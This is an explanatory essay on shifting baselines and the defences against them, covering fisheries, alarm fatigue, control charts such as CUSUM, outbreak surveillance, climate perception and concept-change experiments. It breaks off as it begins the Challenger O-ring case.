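# Fixed reference points and rate-of-change alerts as defences against shifting baselines

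## What is recalibration, and what defences have been proposed against it?

Recalibration is the drift of an observer's or a system's sense of normal towards recent conditions. The best-known description of it comes from fisheries science. *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), by the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly, described how each scientist in his field took the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of their career as the natural state, and measured later losses from there. By the time the next scientist began work, the stocks had fallen further, and the lower level became the new starting point. Each scientist could be right about the years they had seen, but because the starting point kept moving, whole species could dwindle over several careers without anyone recording a large loss.

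A baseline is the state that people compare the present with. A fixed baseline stays the same when new data arrive, while a moving baseline is recomputed from recent data. Pauly's scientists had a shifting baseline because each replaced the reference state with a later, already changed one, and so underestimated the long-run change. The same thing can happen in official documents. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the UK government, used the previous ten years of data to write restoration objectives for the protected area on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025), that choice left out two centuries of loss, so the objectives did not consider restoring the fish communities.

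### Three processes that people confuse

In Pauly's case, people see the present correctly, but earlier generations have not passed on what came before. Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, sets out the criteria that Papworth and colleagues proposed in 2009 for this "generational amnesia". The environment must really have changed, people of all ages must describe its current state accurately, and their view of how much it has changed must depend on their age or experience. The change must be real because old people who wrongly remember a golden age would give the same survey answers.

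Many studies have found that older and younger people hold different baselines. In the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources fell by at least 60% in fifty years, younger fishers named about a quarter as many depleted sites and species as older ones did, according to a study that Soga and Gaston describe in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018). Their later review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), found 73 studies from 30 countries. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. However, this count does not account for the size or statistical significance of each effect, and the studies scored on average 2.0 out of 5 for quality. A gap between old and young also does not show which group is right. Jones, who wants perceptions checked against biological records, writes that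 very little empirical evidence for the syndrome exists, although she did find some when she compared British people's memories of garden birds with long-term counts.

Pauly's claim, which started the field, was also about professionals, and it is still fairly open because most of the evidence is about other people. About 60 of the 77 measures in the 2024 review concern fishers, farmers and others in primary industries. Jones found only three earlier studies of conservation management, none of which met the 2009 criteria. When she compared more and less experienced people at UK nature reserves on six bird species, experience made no significant difference, and she calculated that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. She did not compare reserves with and without records, so her study can't show whether the bird counts that such reserves keep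 explain the result.

People can also live through a change and come to believe that things were always as they are now, which Papworth and colleagues called "personal amnesia". In survey data it looks different from the generational shift Pauly described, because young and old alike report little change when records show a lot. In a related failure of perception, viewers can miss large changes to a scene even when nothing interrupts their view, as Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (2000).

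Habituation, by contrast, is a weakening response to a signal that repeats without consequence. The observer's idea of normal may still be accurate. A nurse who ignores the fortieth alarm of a shift still knows what a healthy pulse is. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* lists regularities of habituation, two of which matter for alarm design: more frequent signals weaken the response faster, and the response recovers at least partly if the signal stops for a while.

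Hospitals know the problem as alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, found no agreed definition in the literature, but common themes were that staff who hear too many alarms respond late, distrust the system or switch it off. The measured effects can be small. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, logged 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments, about one every 30 seconds in the two busier ones. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Each extra second of delay was associated with 4.8 more alarms per hour for low-severity alarms and 128 more for high-severity ones, so staff barely slowed down for the more serious alarms. The delay may come from workload rather than alarm fatigue, because a busy hour also brings more of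 every other kind of work.

### Four defences

Ecologists who write about shifting baseline syndrome have mostly asked for better records. In their 2018 review, Soga and Gaston also recommend restoring habitats and bringing people into contact with nature, which would change the observer rather than the reference. Thresholds and alarms are other ways to guard against recalibration.

| Defence | What it is | Everyday example |
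|---|---|---|
| Archived baseline | Original records or materials that somebody keeps so as to compare later states with them | Dated pencil marks of a child's height on a door frame |
| Pre-committed threshold | A level that people set in advance, together with the response that reaching it requires | A riverside family agrees in summer to leave the house when the water reaches the second step |
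| Rate-of-change alert | An alarm that depends on how fast a quantity moves, not on its level | A heat detector that sounds when a kitchen warms by several degrees a minute, however cool it was to begin with |
| Cumulative alarm | An alarm that depends on the total of many small departures from a reference | An employee notes how many minutes late she leaves work each day, and goes to her manager when the total passes ten hours |

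The standard statistical form of a cumulative alarm is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM.

An alarm's detection delay is the time between the start of a change and the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is how often it sounds when nothing has changed. A more sensitive trigger generally shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers tend to choose sensitivity in safety-critical work because they fear a missed emergency more than a wasted response.

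A made-up fish stock shows how the four defences differ. Suppose the stock starts at 100 and loses 1% a year, leaving it at 67 after forty years. A scientist who arrives in year 20 and takes that year's stock as normal will see a loss of 18% by year 40, when the true loss is 33%. A rate-of-change alert set at 5% a year never sounds. The stock doesn't fall below a threshold of 80 until year 23. A cumulative alarm that adds up each year's shortfall from 100, and sounds when the total reaches 50, does so in year 10, with the stock still at 90. An archive sounds no alarm, but anyone who consults it can see the full loss in any year. If the stock instead drops by 10% in one year and then stays level, the rate-of-change alert sounds at once, the cumulative alarm sounds in the fifth year, and the threshold alarm never sounds. Other trigger levels would give other dates, and because real counts are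 noisy, each alarm would sometimes sound falsely.

An archive is the most direct remedy for a baseline that shifts between generations, because a newcomer can read what no colleague remembers. Jones reproduces two photographs, from 1957 and 2007, of trophy fish that the same boat caught in the same Florida waters, and a viewer needs no training to compare them. An archive also helps against one person's adaptation, if that person consults it. Memory is a poor substitute. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* quotes a researcher's warning that time can warp both individual and collective memories. An archive does nothing against habituation, because it sends no signal that anyone could tire of.

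The main weakness of monitoring is that it started late. Soga and Gaston (2018) report that most European biodiversity monitoring schemes began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure had already passed half its present magnitude. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct earlier conditions. One model that Soga and Gaston cite estimates that the world's predatory fish declined by two-thirds over the last hundred years. In *Changing perceptions*, Thurstan and Klein (2016) argue for more such reconstructions, but they grant that colleagues have some grounds for distrusting historical data, which can be biased, imprecise and hard to join to modern series.

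A threshold set in advance works best against one person's adaptation, because people choose it before they have had time to get used to the change. It works for the next generation only if successors leave it alone and it was based on an old enough record. The Dogger Bank objectives were also set in advance, but they took an impoverished sea as their starting point. Habituation can also weaken a threshold. A family that plans to leave when floodwater reaches the second step will start staying put if the water reaches that step every spring but never the door.

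The rate-of-change alert needs no old records, so it is useful where none exist, and it can catch a fast change while the level still looks harmless. It is close to useless against Pauly's problem, because a century of loss may contain no single alarming year. For one person's adaptation, it helps only with changes faster than a set threshold, and the slow changes that people find hardest to see may well fall below it. If that threshold is based on recent rates of change, the alert will recalibrate as people do.

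A cumulative alarm is designed to catch gradual changes. It can counter one person's adaptation, and it can work across generations as long as the reference stays fixed and each new set of staff inherits the running total. The original problem returns if a successor resets the total to zero or moves the reference to current conditions.

None of the four defences cures habituation, and the three that can trigger a warning may cause it. Fewer, better-spaced signals help. Being open about errors may also help. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies issuing warnings be transparent, to limit scepticism and keep trust.

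### Detection, response and harm

A defence succeeds at detection if it shows a change earlier than people would otherwise have noticed it. It succeeds at response if somebody then does something they would not have done without it, and at reducing harm if fewer fish stocks collapse or fewer patients die as a result. Success at detection is the easiest to demonstrate, and people often offer it as proof of the other two.

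Tornado warnings in the United States show why that will not do. The National Weather Service scores its forecasters on the probability of detection, which is hits divided by hits plus misses, and on the false-alarm ratio, which is false alarms divided by false alarms plus hits. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, point out that neither score measures what the public does on hearing a warning. They also report that 74% of tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. (That figure is a ratio, not a false-alarm rate, and the two can lie far apart. If an alarm sounds in 3% of 1,000 quiet weeks and in nine of ten dangerous ones, its false-alarm rate is 3%, yet 30 of its 39 alarms, or 77%, are false.)

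Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of severe weather and found that those in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to take protective action. But the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, and almost two-thirds of respondents rated their frequency at one or two on a ten-point scale. Conscious distrust therefore does not explain the result well, and some other difference between counties may be responsible. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such link in the southeastern states in *Cry Wolf Effect*, which used four surveys covering 4,162 people, according to its official record. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing treats the effect as established, but these two studies together do not establish it.

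Even a perfect detector cannot ensure that people respond. According to the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, weather warnings have become more timely and accurate, but massive losses of life have still occurred because people did not always heed them. Archives have the same limitation. Soga and Gaston concede in their 2018 review that even very good evidence of past conditions has not always convinced people.

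People may respond to an alarm without reducing harm. They may act too late or do the wrong thing, and a needless evacuation or treatment can itself do damage. Harm may also fall for unrelated reasons, so a drop in deaths after a new alarm is introduced proves little without a comparison group. Tornado research has tended to measure response and harm separately. An analysis of casualty records that Trainor and colleagues cite found deaths and injuries 29% to 40% more likely where the false-alarm ratio was high, but such records do not show who took shelter. The surveys do, but they don't measure whether sheltering saved people.

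A defence can also reduce harm without detecting anything sooner. The riverside family would see the water rising with or without their rule, but the rule lets them decide in advance, during dry weather, whether they will leave.

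## Why can an alarm that uses recent data as its baseline miss slow change?

The invented fish stock in the previous section fell by exactly 1% a year. Real measurements fluctuate from one reading to the next, and an alarm has to separate lasting change from that noise. Suppose an instrument gives one reading per period, and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of readings land within 1 of the true level. The true level starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per period. After 100 periods it has risen by five standard deviations, too much to mistake for noise, but the rise from one period to the next is only a twentieth of a standard deviation.

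Suppose an alarm compares each new reading with the mean of the previous 20 and sounds when the gap exceeds 3. If the true level starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per period, the baseline readings are on average 10.5 periods old, so their mean trails the current level by 10.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The expected gap reaches that value in period 20 and then stays there, because the baseline rises as fast as the readings. In period 1,000 the true level is 50, but the expected gap is still 0.525. The alarm replaces its baseline every period, as Pauly's fisheries scientists did every generation.

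Noise will still set off the alarm occasionally. A gap above 3 occurs about once in 590 periods when nothing is changing, and about once in 130 with the drift. The rate with drift stays the same however far the drift has gone. The gap will usually have closed by the next period, so whoever investigates has good reason to call it a false alarm.

Against a fixed baseline of 0, the expected gap keeps growing and reaches 3 in period 60. Noise tends to make the first alarm sound earlier, so half of all such alarms would have sounded by period 31.

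### Single readings, running totals and weighted averages

A Shewhart chart triggers an alarm when a single reading is too far from a fixed baseline. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s to check factory output. The usual limit is three standard deviations above or below the baseline. Because each reading is tested separately, ten readings in a row at two standard deviations above the baseline have no more effect than one.

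The CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 and which hospitals later applied to surgeons and doctors, keeps a running total instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

x(t) is the newest reading, expressed as its distance from the fixed baseline in standard deviations, and S(t−1) is the total carried over from the previous period. Subtracting the allowance k from each reading lets ordinary noise around the baseline pull the total down. Taking the larger of the result and zero prevents a long quiet spell from building up a deficit that a later rise would have to cancel first. The alarm sounds when S(t) passes a limit, h. This total detects only rises, so detecting falls requires a second one with the signs reversed.

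People usually set the allowance, k, to half the size of the shift they want to detect quickly. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) explains why a smaller allowance can slow detection of that shift. With k at zero, the total responds to any rise, so the limit, h, has to be high to keep false alarms down, and the total takes longer to reach it. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which changes are worth detecting.

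With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the drift adds nothing to the expected total for the first ten periods, because the level has not yet risen above 0.5. Period 11 adds 0.05, period 12 adds 0.10, and the additions keep growing until the total passes 5 in period 24. By then the level has risen by 1.2 standard deviations, less than half the rise at which a single reading is expected to cross the Shewhart limit.

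A third chart uses an exponentially weighted moving average, which Roberts introduced in 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. Each period it computes z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t−1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, the newest reading has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. The chart compares this average, a smoothed estimate of the present, with a baseline that stays fixed. With λ at 0.2 and a limit that gives the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM above, the expected average also crosses its limit in period 24.

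Statisticians compare charts by their average run length, the average number of periods before an alarm. If nothing has changed, this is the average wait for a false alarm, and longer is better. After a change it is the average detection delay. An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives these values for an abrupt, lasting shift:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart (limit 3) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
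|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

After a shift of one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes about 44 periods to raise an alarm and the other two take about 10, even though the Shewhart chart also gives more false alarms. Lowering its limit to about 2.3 standard deviations would cut the delay to about 10 periods, but it would then give a false alarm about every 47 periods. The Shewhart chart is better only for large jumps, above about 2.5 standard deviations according to *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a post by the statistical software maker JMP. Factories often run a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side to catch both large jumps and smaller shifts.

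In the row for a shift of 0.5, the expected path is a poor guide to when the chart will sound. The allowance exactly cancels the shift, so the total on that path stays at zero. In practice the chart sounds after 38 periods on average, because chance runs of high readings push the total to the alarm threshold.

The advantage also appears in real data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied a CUSUM chart and a Shewhart chart to records of escalator faults and repairs. By the sixteenth observation, the CUSUM had passed a level that would produce a false alarm only about once in 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart never signalled, even with a limit that would allow one false alarm in 50.

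More elaborate designs have added little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based'' Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) repeated a published comparison between plain CUSUM charts and versions with extra rules about runs of high readings. With corrected limits and 100 million simulated runs, it found no convincing reason to abandon the plain version. *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (2021) recommends the weighted average over newer designs because it was the fastest in that study at detecting changes of up to 1.5 standard deviations.

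A running total also accumulates any error in the baseline. A baseline estimated from 20 readings will typically be off by about 0.22 standard deviations. According to JMP, a CUSUM sounds after 139 periods on average when the readings sit 0.25 standard deviations from the baseline. The chart responds the same way whether the process has moved or the baseline was wrong from the start, so a baseline error of that size would cause false alarms more than three times as often. The same error affects a Shewhart chart less, shortening the average time to a false alarm from 370 periods to 281.

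Stray readings, by contrast, cause false alarms. In *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019), a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM both had about 500 periods between false alarms on clean data. When the data included stray readings, the interval fell to 87 periods for the Shewhart chart and 265 for the CUSUM. The Shewhart chart's interval fell further because one extreme value is enough to trigger it.

### Measuring the rate of change

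A rate-of-change alert seems to avoid the problem entirely, because a steady drift has the same slope in its thousandth period as in its first. As long as the alert compares that slope with a fixed limit, the drift cannot become part of the baseline.

Noise hides slow change between consecutive readings. The expected difference from one reading to the next is 0.05, but both readings carry noise, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2, or about 1.41, which is 28 times as large. Comparing readings further apart helps because the expected difference grows with the interval while the standard deviation stays at 1.41. But the readings have to be 85 periods apart before the expected difference reaches three standard deviations.

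Fitting a straight line through all the readings makes better use of them. For n evenly spaced readings with a noise of 1, the standard error of the fitted slope is

1 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

Fricker and colleagues derive the expression under the root in an appendix. With 10 readings, the standard error is 0.110, over twice the drift. It falls to 0.039 with 20 readings and 0.016 with 36, the smallest number of readings for which a slope of 0.05 exceeds three standard errors.

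Short windows therefore produce more false alarms. Suppose an alert sounds whenever the fitted slope exceeds 0.05. When nothing has changed, it will sound in about a third of 10-reading windows, a tenth of 20-reading windows and fewer than one in a thousand 36-reading windows. During the drift, it will sound in only half the windows, whatever their length, because the slope estimates scatter evenly around 0.05. Lowering the limit would catch more of the drift but also cause more false alarms.

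A long window has to fill with readings from after the change, so this alert takes 36 periods where the CUSUM takes 24. A long window also dilutes a sharp rise that lasts only five periods. Halving the drift to 0.025 raises the required window to 56 readings, and the same arithmetic limits how soon anyone could detect faster AI progress. However, the slope alert works even when nobody knows the starting level, whereas the CUSUM's 24 periods assume a correct baseline.

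### When an outbreak enters its own baseline

Health agencies use moving baselines because emergency department visits for coughs vary with the season and the day of the week. An alarm with one fixed level would sound every winter. Some systems also have no past data to use as a baseline. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and many health departments have used, began as a tool for short events such as the Olympic Games.

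Of the three EARS methods, C1 compares today's count with the mean of the previous seven days and sounds when the count is more than three standard deviations higher. C2 does the same but leaves two days between the baseline and today, and C3 combines three days of C2 results. Fricker and colleagues point out that C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts with a moving baseline, although publications often call the EARS methods CUSUMs. Under the drift of 0.05, the expected gap between today's count and the baseline mean would settle at 0.2 for C1 and 0.3 for C2.

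If C1 fails to sound in the first days of an outbreak, the new cases enter the seven-day baseline. They raise its mean, and usually its standard deviation, so each later count looks less unusual. Fricker and colleagues measured this by adding simulated outbreaks to twelve patterns of background illness. The outbreaks lasted 3 to 15 days, rising to a peak and then falling. The researchers first adjusted every method to give one false alarm per 100 days on average, so that no method could look better simply by sounding more often. Among the largest outbreaks in one pattern, C1 missed a greater share of long ones than short ones. C2's two-day gap removed much of this problem.

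In the simulations, the EARS methods generally detected fewer than 30% of outbreaks, except the largest. A CUSUM with an eight-week moving baseline did much better. In one pattern, it detected nearly 80% of the longest-lasting medium-sized outbreaks, while C1 and C2 detected 25% to 35%, although they could be a day or two faster when they did detect an outbreak. The longer baseline explains only part of the difference. When Fricker and colleagues gave a Shewhart rule the same eight weeks of data, it still missed many more outbreaks than the CUSUM.

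Their CUSUM would still completely miss the drift of 0.05. Each day they fitted a straight line to the previous 56 days, adjusting for the day of the week, used it to forecast the day's count, and added the forecast error to the running total. A line fitted to a steady drift rises at the same rate as the drift, so the expected error is zero. That suits an agency that wants to ignore population growth and find a two-week outbreak. The good results are for outbreaks much shorter than the baseline, so they don't support using such an alarm for changes that take years.

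*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) tested similar methods on real cases of the mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. Two epidemiologists identified 15 outbreaks in the records from 1991 to 2004. With false alarms on about one quiet day in 200, C1 and C2 each detected 53% of the outbreaks. A CUSUM built for irregular counts detected 87% with the same seven-day baseline and two-day gap as C2, and all 15 with a 28-day baseline. With false alarms on only about one quiet day in 1,000, C1 detected 27% and C2 40%, while the 28-day CUSUM still detected 93%.

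The CUSUM was slower on the outbreaks that were easy to detect. C2 had a median delay of zero days on the outbreaks it detected at the looser setting, compared with five days for the 28-day CUSUM. If the outbreaks each method missed are included, with a delay equal to their whole length, C2's median rises to 32 days and the CUSUM's stays at five. However, there were only 15 outbreaks, and at the looser setting none of the individual differences in detection between EARS and CUSUM methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

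By contrast, when *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* tested six algorithms on hospital infections, a CUSUM of the same type found five of seven sporadic outbreaks, while EARS and the other four algorithms found all seven. But an outbreak counted as found only if the algorithm flagged its first time interval, which puts a CUSUM at a disadvantage because its running total takes several readings to build up.

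The two-day gap in C2 is the simplest remedy for contamination. Watkins and colleagues also used it in their CUSUM to keep a slow rise in cases out of the baseline. During a longer drift, the expected difference from the baseline still levels off, but a gap makes it level off at a higher value. In the 20-period example, a gap of 10 periods raises that value from 0.525 to 1.025. Raising it to 3 would take a gap of 50 periods, and with a baseline that old, the alarm would be hardly quicker than one with a fixed baseline.

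*Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* used a 50-day baseline, a 10-day gap and a filter that automatically corrected suspected outbreak counts to keep them out of the baseline. The filter relies on the alarm's detection limit, so a rise that stays below the limit enters the baseline uncorrected. The control charts also worked on the difference between each day's count and the count a week earlier. A steady drift produces a constant difference, which soon becomes the baseline.

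Other systems keep past outbreaks in the baseline but give them less weight, so that last year's epidemic does not make this year's look normal. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* proposed a new weighting scheme for the system that had monitored infections in England and Wales for nearly two decades, along with changes to how it handled trends, seasons and random variation. The revised system greatly reduced false reports. When *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested the old algorithm and two newer ones on 959 diseases, the old one typically had about twice the false-positive rate of the newer ones. Because the revision changed several things at once, the weighting may explain only part of the improvement. *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings* (Duchemin, Noufaily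 and Hocine, 2023) later introduced another weighting scheme, for sick leave across many companies.

Down-weighting only affects outbreaks that stand out from the weeks around them. In a slow rise, no week stands out, so all the data keep their full weight. The original English algorithm, described in *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, also fits a time trend to the baseline, so a steady increase becomes part of the expected count. Under such a system, a disease could become steadily more common for ten years and set off hardly more alarms than one that had stayed at the same level.

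## Do fixed reference points change what people notice and decide?

People's idea of normal weather also follows recent conditions. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) estimated how quickly this idea changes, using 2.18 billion posts by Twitter users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They assumed that people comment on weather they find unusual, so they counted the posts containing weather words in each county each week. They compared each week's temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that week of the year. Because some places and seasons had warmed or cooled more than others since then, they could check whether people reacted less to an unusual temperature after several years of it.

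In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew extra comment where such cold was new, but not where people had experienced it for more than five years in a row. People seemed to compare the present with weather from two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier. Unusual heat in humid places lost its novelty even faster, though that estimate is less precise and comes from a smaller sample.

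After several warm years, people commented less on warmth but more on cold, as they would if their idea of normal had moved. This counts against explaining the drop in posts as habituation, in which people still find the weather strange but are tired of saying so. People had not become more comfortable with extreme temperatures. After five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them, these temperatures still went with a more negative mood in posts that didn't mention the weather.

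During steady warming, a baseline like this trails the current temperature by a constant amount, as an alarm's moving baseline does. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of this baseline to 40 simulations of the US climate up to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. Warming was very large relative to the 1981–2010 average but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and 26% of years were cooler than people would have expected. The projection assumes that people will adjust at the same speed to temperatures outside the range of the data. It also covers only average temperatures, and people may find storms and wildfires harder to get used to.

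### Categories that move with their contents

A person's standards can also shift within a single session. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50% in the first 200 trials to 6% from trial 351 onwards. By the last 200 trials, the second group was calling some in-between dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

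The same thing happened with 48 students who judged whether faces were threatening. In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected proposals for experiments. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier.

Warning students or asking them to be consistent did little to prevent the shift. Students who knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer still widened what they counted as blue. In a version with 91 students, the researchers asked some to judge a colour the same way if they saw it again, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. Compared with no instruction, the coefficient that measures the shift was about 30% smaller with the instruction and prize, but about 27% larger with the instruction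 alone.

When conditions get worse, bad cases become more common. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of such an increase with only 22 students. They raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, and the students became less likely to call borderline dots blue. If people do the same outside the laboratory, they will stop counting borderline cases as problems as conditions get worse.

One explanation is that people judge each item by where it falls among those they have seen recently. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study by Levari that supports this explanation. The effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also included more extreme examples, so that in-between items kept their relative position. Albrecht and Spektor also doubt that the effect is universal, because other researchers found it in judgements of women's body size but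 not of men's.

Levari's students tried to be consistent from memory, with nothing fixed to check their answers against. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) gave people such a check by telling them after every dot whether they were right, according to a fixed dividing line. Among the 51 people they analysed, the category widened without this feedback, as before. With feedback, the shift reversed, and people called fewer dots blue when the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, even missing some that were plainly blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who see their errors notice that most are now false alarms, and become too cautious. Radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

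Feedback therefore replaced one error with another, and it is unavailable in most real tasks because observers are needed only when the right answers aren't already known. Showing people examples of the category is more practical and closer to an archived baseline, but it did not reverse the shift. Training may help more. In a second experiment, which used shapes instead of colours, people who had feedback first did not widen the category after the feedback stopped, although they stayed overcautious. Lyu and colleagues also cite a study of fingerprint examiners whose judgements did not shift in either direction without feedback.

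### The same warming as temperatures or as a frozen lake

A fixed line can also be part of the display. The idea for one test of this came from Princeton, New Jersey, where Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, talked to long-term residents and searched newspaper archives. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, reports that she learned that skating on the local lake had declined steeply over a century and that the lake had not frozen over for several years.

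In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The rest saw a graph of whether the lake froze in each of those years. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs, and the two graphs in each pair had equally strong trends, as measured by correlation with time.

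On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. They also thought that the temperature had changed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they had not seen any temperatures. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version of the study, reports a difference in perceived impact of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). This is a modest effect. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The result held in a replication with 440 people, and in another experiment with 301 people that added a trend line to the temperature graph.

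Both groups saw the whole 80-year record at once, so both had an archived baseline. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a yes-or-no line to an archive, but it doesn't test how much an archive helps people who would otherwise rely on memory.

In a second experiment with 398 people, the researchers tested whether the lake graph made people see a sudden change. Of those who saw it, 73% reported a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of those who saw a temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the change.

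To explain this, Liu and colleagues modelled an observer who looks for a single break in a series of N readings. For each year i, the model works out how probable the data would be if all the readings up to that year came from one distribution and all the later ones came from another:

P(break at i | data) ∝ P(break at i) × P(x₁, …, xᵢ | θ₁) × P(xᵢ₊₁, …, x_N | θ₂)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the observer's belief before seeing the data, which the researchers set equal for every year. θ₁ and θ₂ describe the readings before and after the break. For the lake, each is a probability of freezing. For temperature, each is a mean, and the spread of readings around it is the same before and after the break.

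Suppose the chance that the lake freezes falls evenly from 90% to 10% over 80 years. The lake will freeze in most of the early winters but few of the late ones, so some year near the middle will separate the two groups fairly cleanly. With temperatures, ordinary variation around the mean can account for much of the gradual rise in the model, and no year stands out as clearly. Across 30 matched pairs of series, the model's probabilities were more concentrated on a few years for the lake than for temperature. When the researchers made the model assume too little variation in the temperatures, it found sharper breaks there too.

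This explanation also leads to the main objection to the yes-or-no display, which is that most people reported a break that did not exist. Every series in these two experiments changed gradually. Liu and colleagues reply that they did not select data to mislead anyone, since both graphs contained equally strong trends. They are right about the data, but the impression of a break was still inaccurate. The model also cannot represent gradual change. It shows where an observer who expects a break would place it, but it does not show that careful reasoning would lead someone to see one. Because nobody can say what the correct impact rating was, the lake graph may have corrected an underestimate or produced an overestimate.

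However, the illusion may matter less than the researchers suggest. People who reported a break rated the impact higher, but among those who reported none or were unsure, the average rating was still 6.95 in the lake group and 6.53 in the temperature group. If as few people had reported a break in the lake group as in the temperature group, the gap between the groups would have shrunk by only about a fifth. The illusion could explain more of the gap than this, because a yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how strongly people perceive a break.

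Feelings about skating could also explain the effect. The researchers showed 200 people the same yes-or-no graphs, with the outcomes labelled either as "froze" and "did not freeze" or as below and above 29°F. The labels made some difference when the trend was unclear but little when it was clear. This is encouraging for setting thresholds on quantities that have no natural one.

A final experiment with 247 participants used records from real lakes. The average rating was 7.76 for the lake records and 6.71 for the temperatures. However, the researchers had picked the five lakes with the strongest trends. A yes-or-no record also shows a change only if the quantity crosses a threshold. A colder town could warm by several degrees without any change in its lake record if the lake still froze every winter.

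Participants took about two minutes and saw all the data at once, so the experiments can't show whether people would get used to a lake that no longer freezes. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that people might get used to it within a few years unless they kept seeing the early part of the record. Liu and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone acted differently.

### Limits on a decision

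Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) describes a laboratory experiment on why people put more money into failing projects. Participants made an investment decision, learned that it had gone badly and then decided how much more to commit. The researchers compared several ways of discouraging further investment. One was to set minimum target levels, with a change of policy if the results fell short.

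The targets reduced commitment to the failing choice. So did making a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of on the result. Fear of blame therefore seems to be part of the problem, and targets don't remove it. An exercise of this kind can show that a target affects the next decision, but not whether the target would stay in place through years of deadlines in an organisation whose members are free to revise it.

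The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is a well-known case in which people stopped keeping to a limit. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, and the design made no allowance for hot gas eroding them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, came to accept this erosion.

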